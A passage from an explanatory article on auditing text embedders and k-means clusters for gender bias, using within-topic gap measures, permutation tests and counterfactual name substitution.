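Weaker evidence comes from research on identifying anonymous authors. In *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, Wyss and Overdorf (2025) removed the true author from the list of candidates, which forced the classifier to choose someone else. It tended to choose people who shared a demographic characteristic with the true author, such as gender, age or native language. Writing can therefore be similar within a group, but these classifiers, unlike search embedders, learn to tell authors apart.

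### Checking the clusters directly

The simplest check is to count how many members of each group are in each cluster, but an imbalance is easy to mistake for bias in the embeddings. *Gender Representation and Bias in Indian Civil Service Mock Interviews* (2024) clustered interview questions with MiniLM and k-means. One cluster, about gender equality, contained 4.19% of the questions put to women and 1.43% of those put to men. The embedder correctly grouped questions on the same subject, and the imbalance arose because interviewers asked women about that subject more often.

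To test the embedder, the comparison has to stay within a topic. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, did this for a classifier that predicts occupations from biographies. They measured the gap in accuracy between men and women separately for each occupation and then combined the gaps. For clusters, a similar measure for topic t is:

gap(t) = ½ × Σ | share of women's documents on t in cluster c − share of men's documents on t in cluster c |

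The sum runs over all clusters. The gap is 0 if women's and men's documents on the topic are distributed across the clusters in the same way, and 1 if they never share a cluster. In the two-coordinate example, the gap is 1 for both topics when k-means splits by gender and 0 when k-means splits by topic. If the topic were not held fixed, the last row of the first table would give a gap of 0.1, only because women in that row write about health slightly more often.

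Small samples can produce a gap by chance, so the tester should shuffle the gender labels within each topic many times and compare the real gap with the shuffled ones. The topic labels must come from people or another source independent of the embedder, because topics taken from its own clusters would hide the problem. The topics also need to be narrow. If "health" covers both midwifery and sports injuries, some of the gap may reflect which subject each writer chose.

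Even with narrow topics, a tester can't tell from a gap which part of the text caused it. Counterfactual substitution can help. The tester changes only the names and pronouns, or rewrites the text in another dialect, then embeds the new version and assigns it to the nearest of the original cluster centres. The tester then counts how many documents change cluster.

Running k-means again on the altered collection is a broader test, since the centres can move too. For example, the tester could give every author a name from the same group and check whether clusters that had separated men from women now mix them. K-means can give different results from different starting points, so both runs should use the same ones. Repeating the original run from other starting points shows how much the clusters change because of the starting points alone.

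The tester should also swap names within each group, as in the résumé rankings, to see how many documents move to another cluster after any name change.
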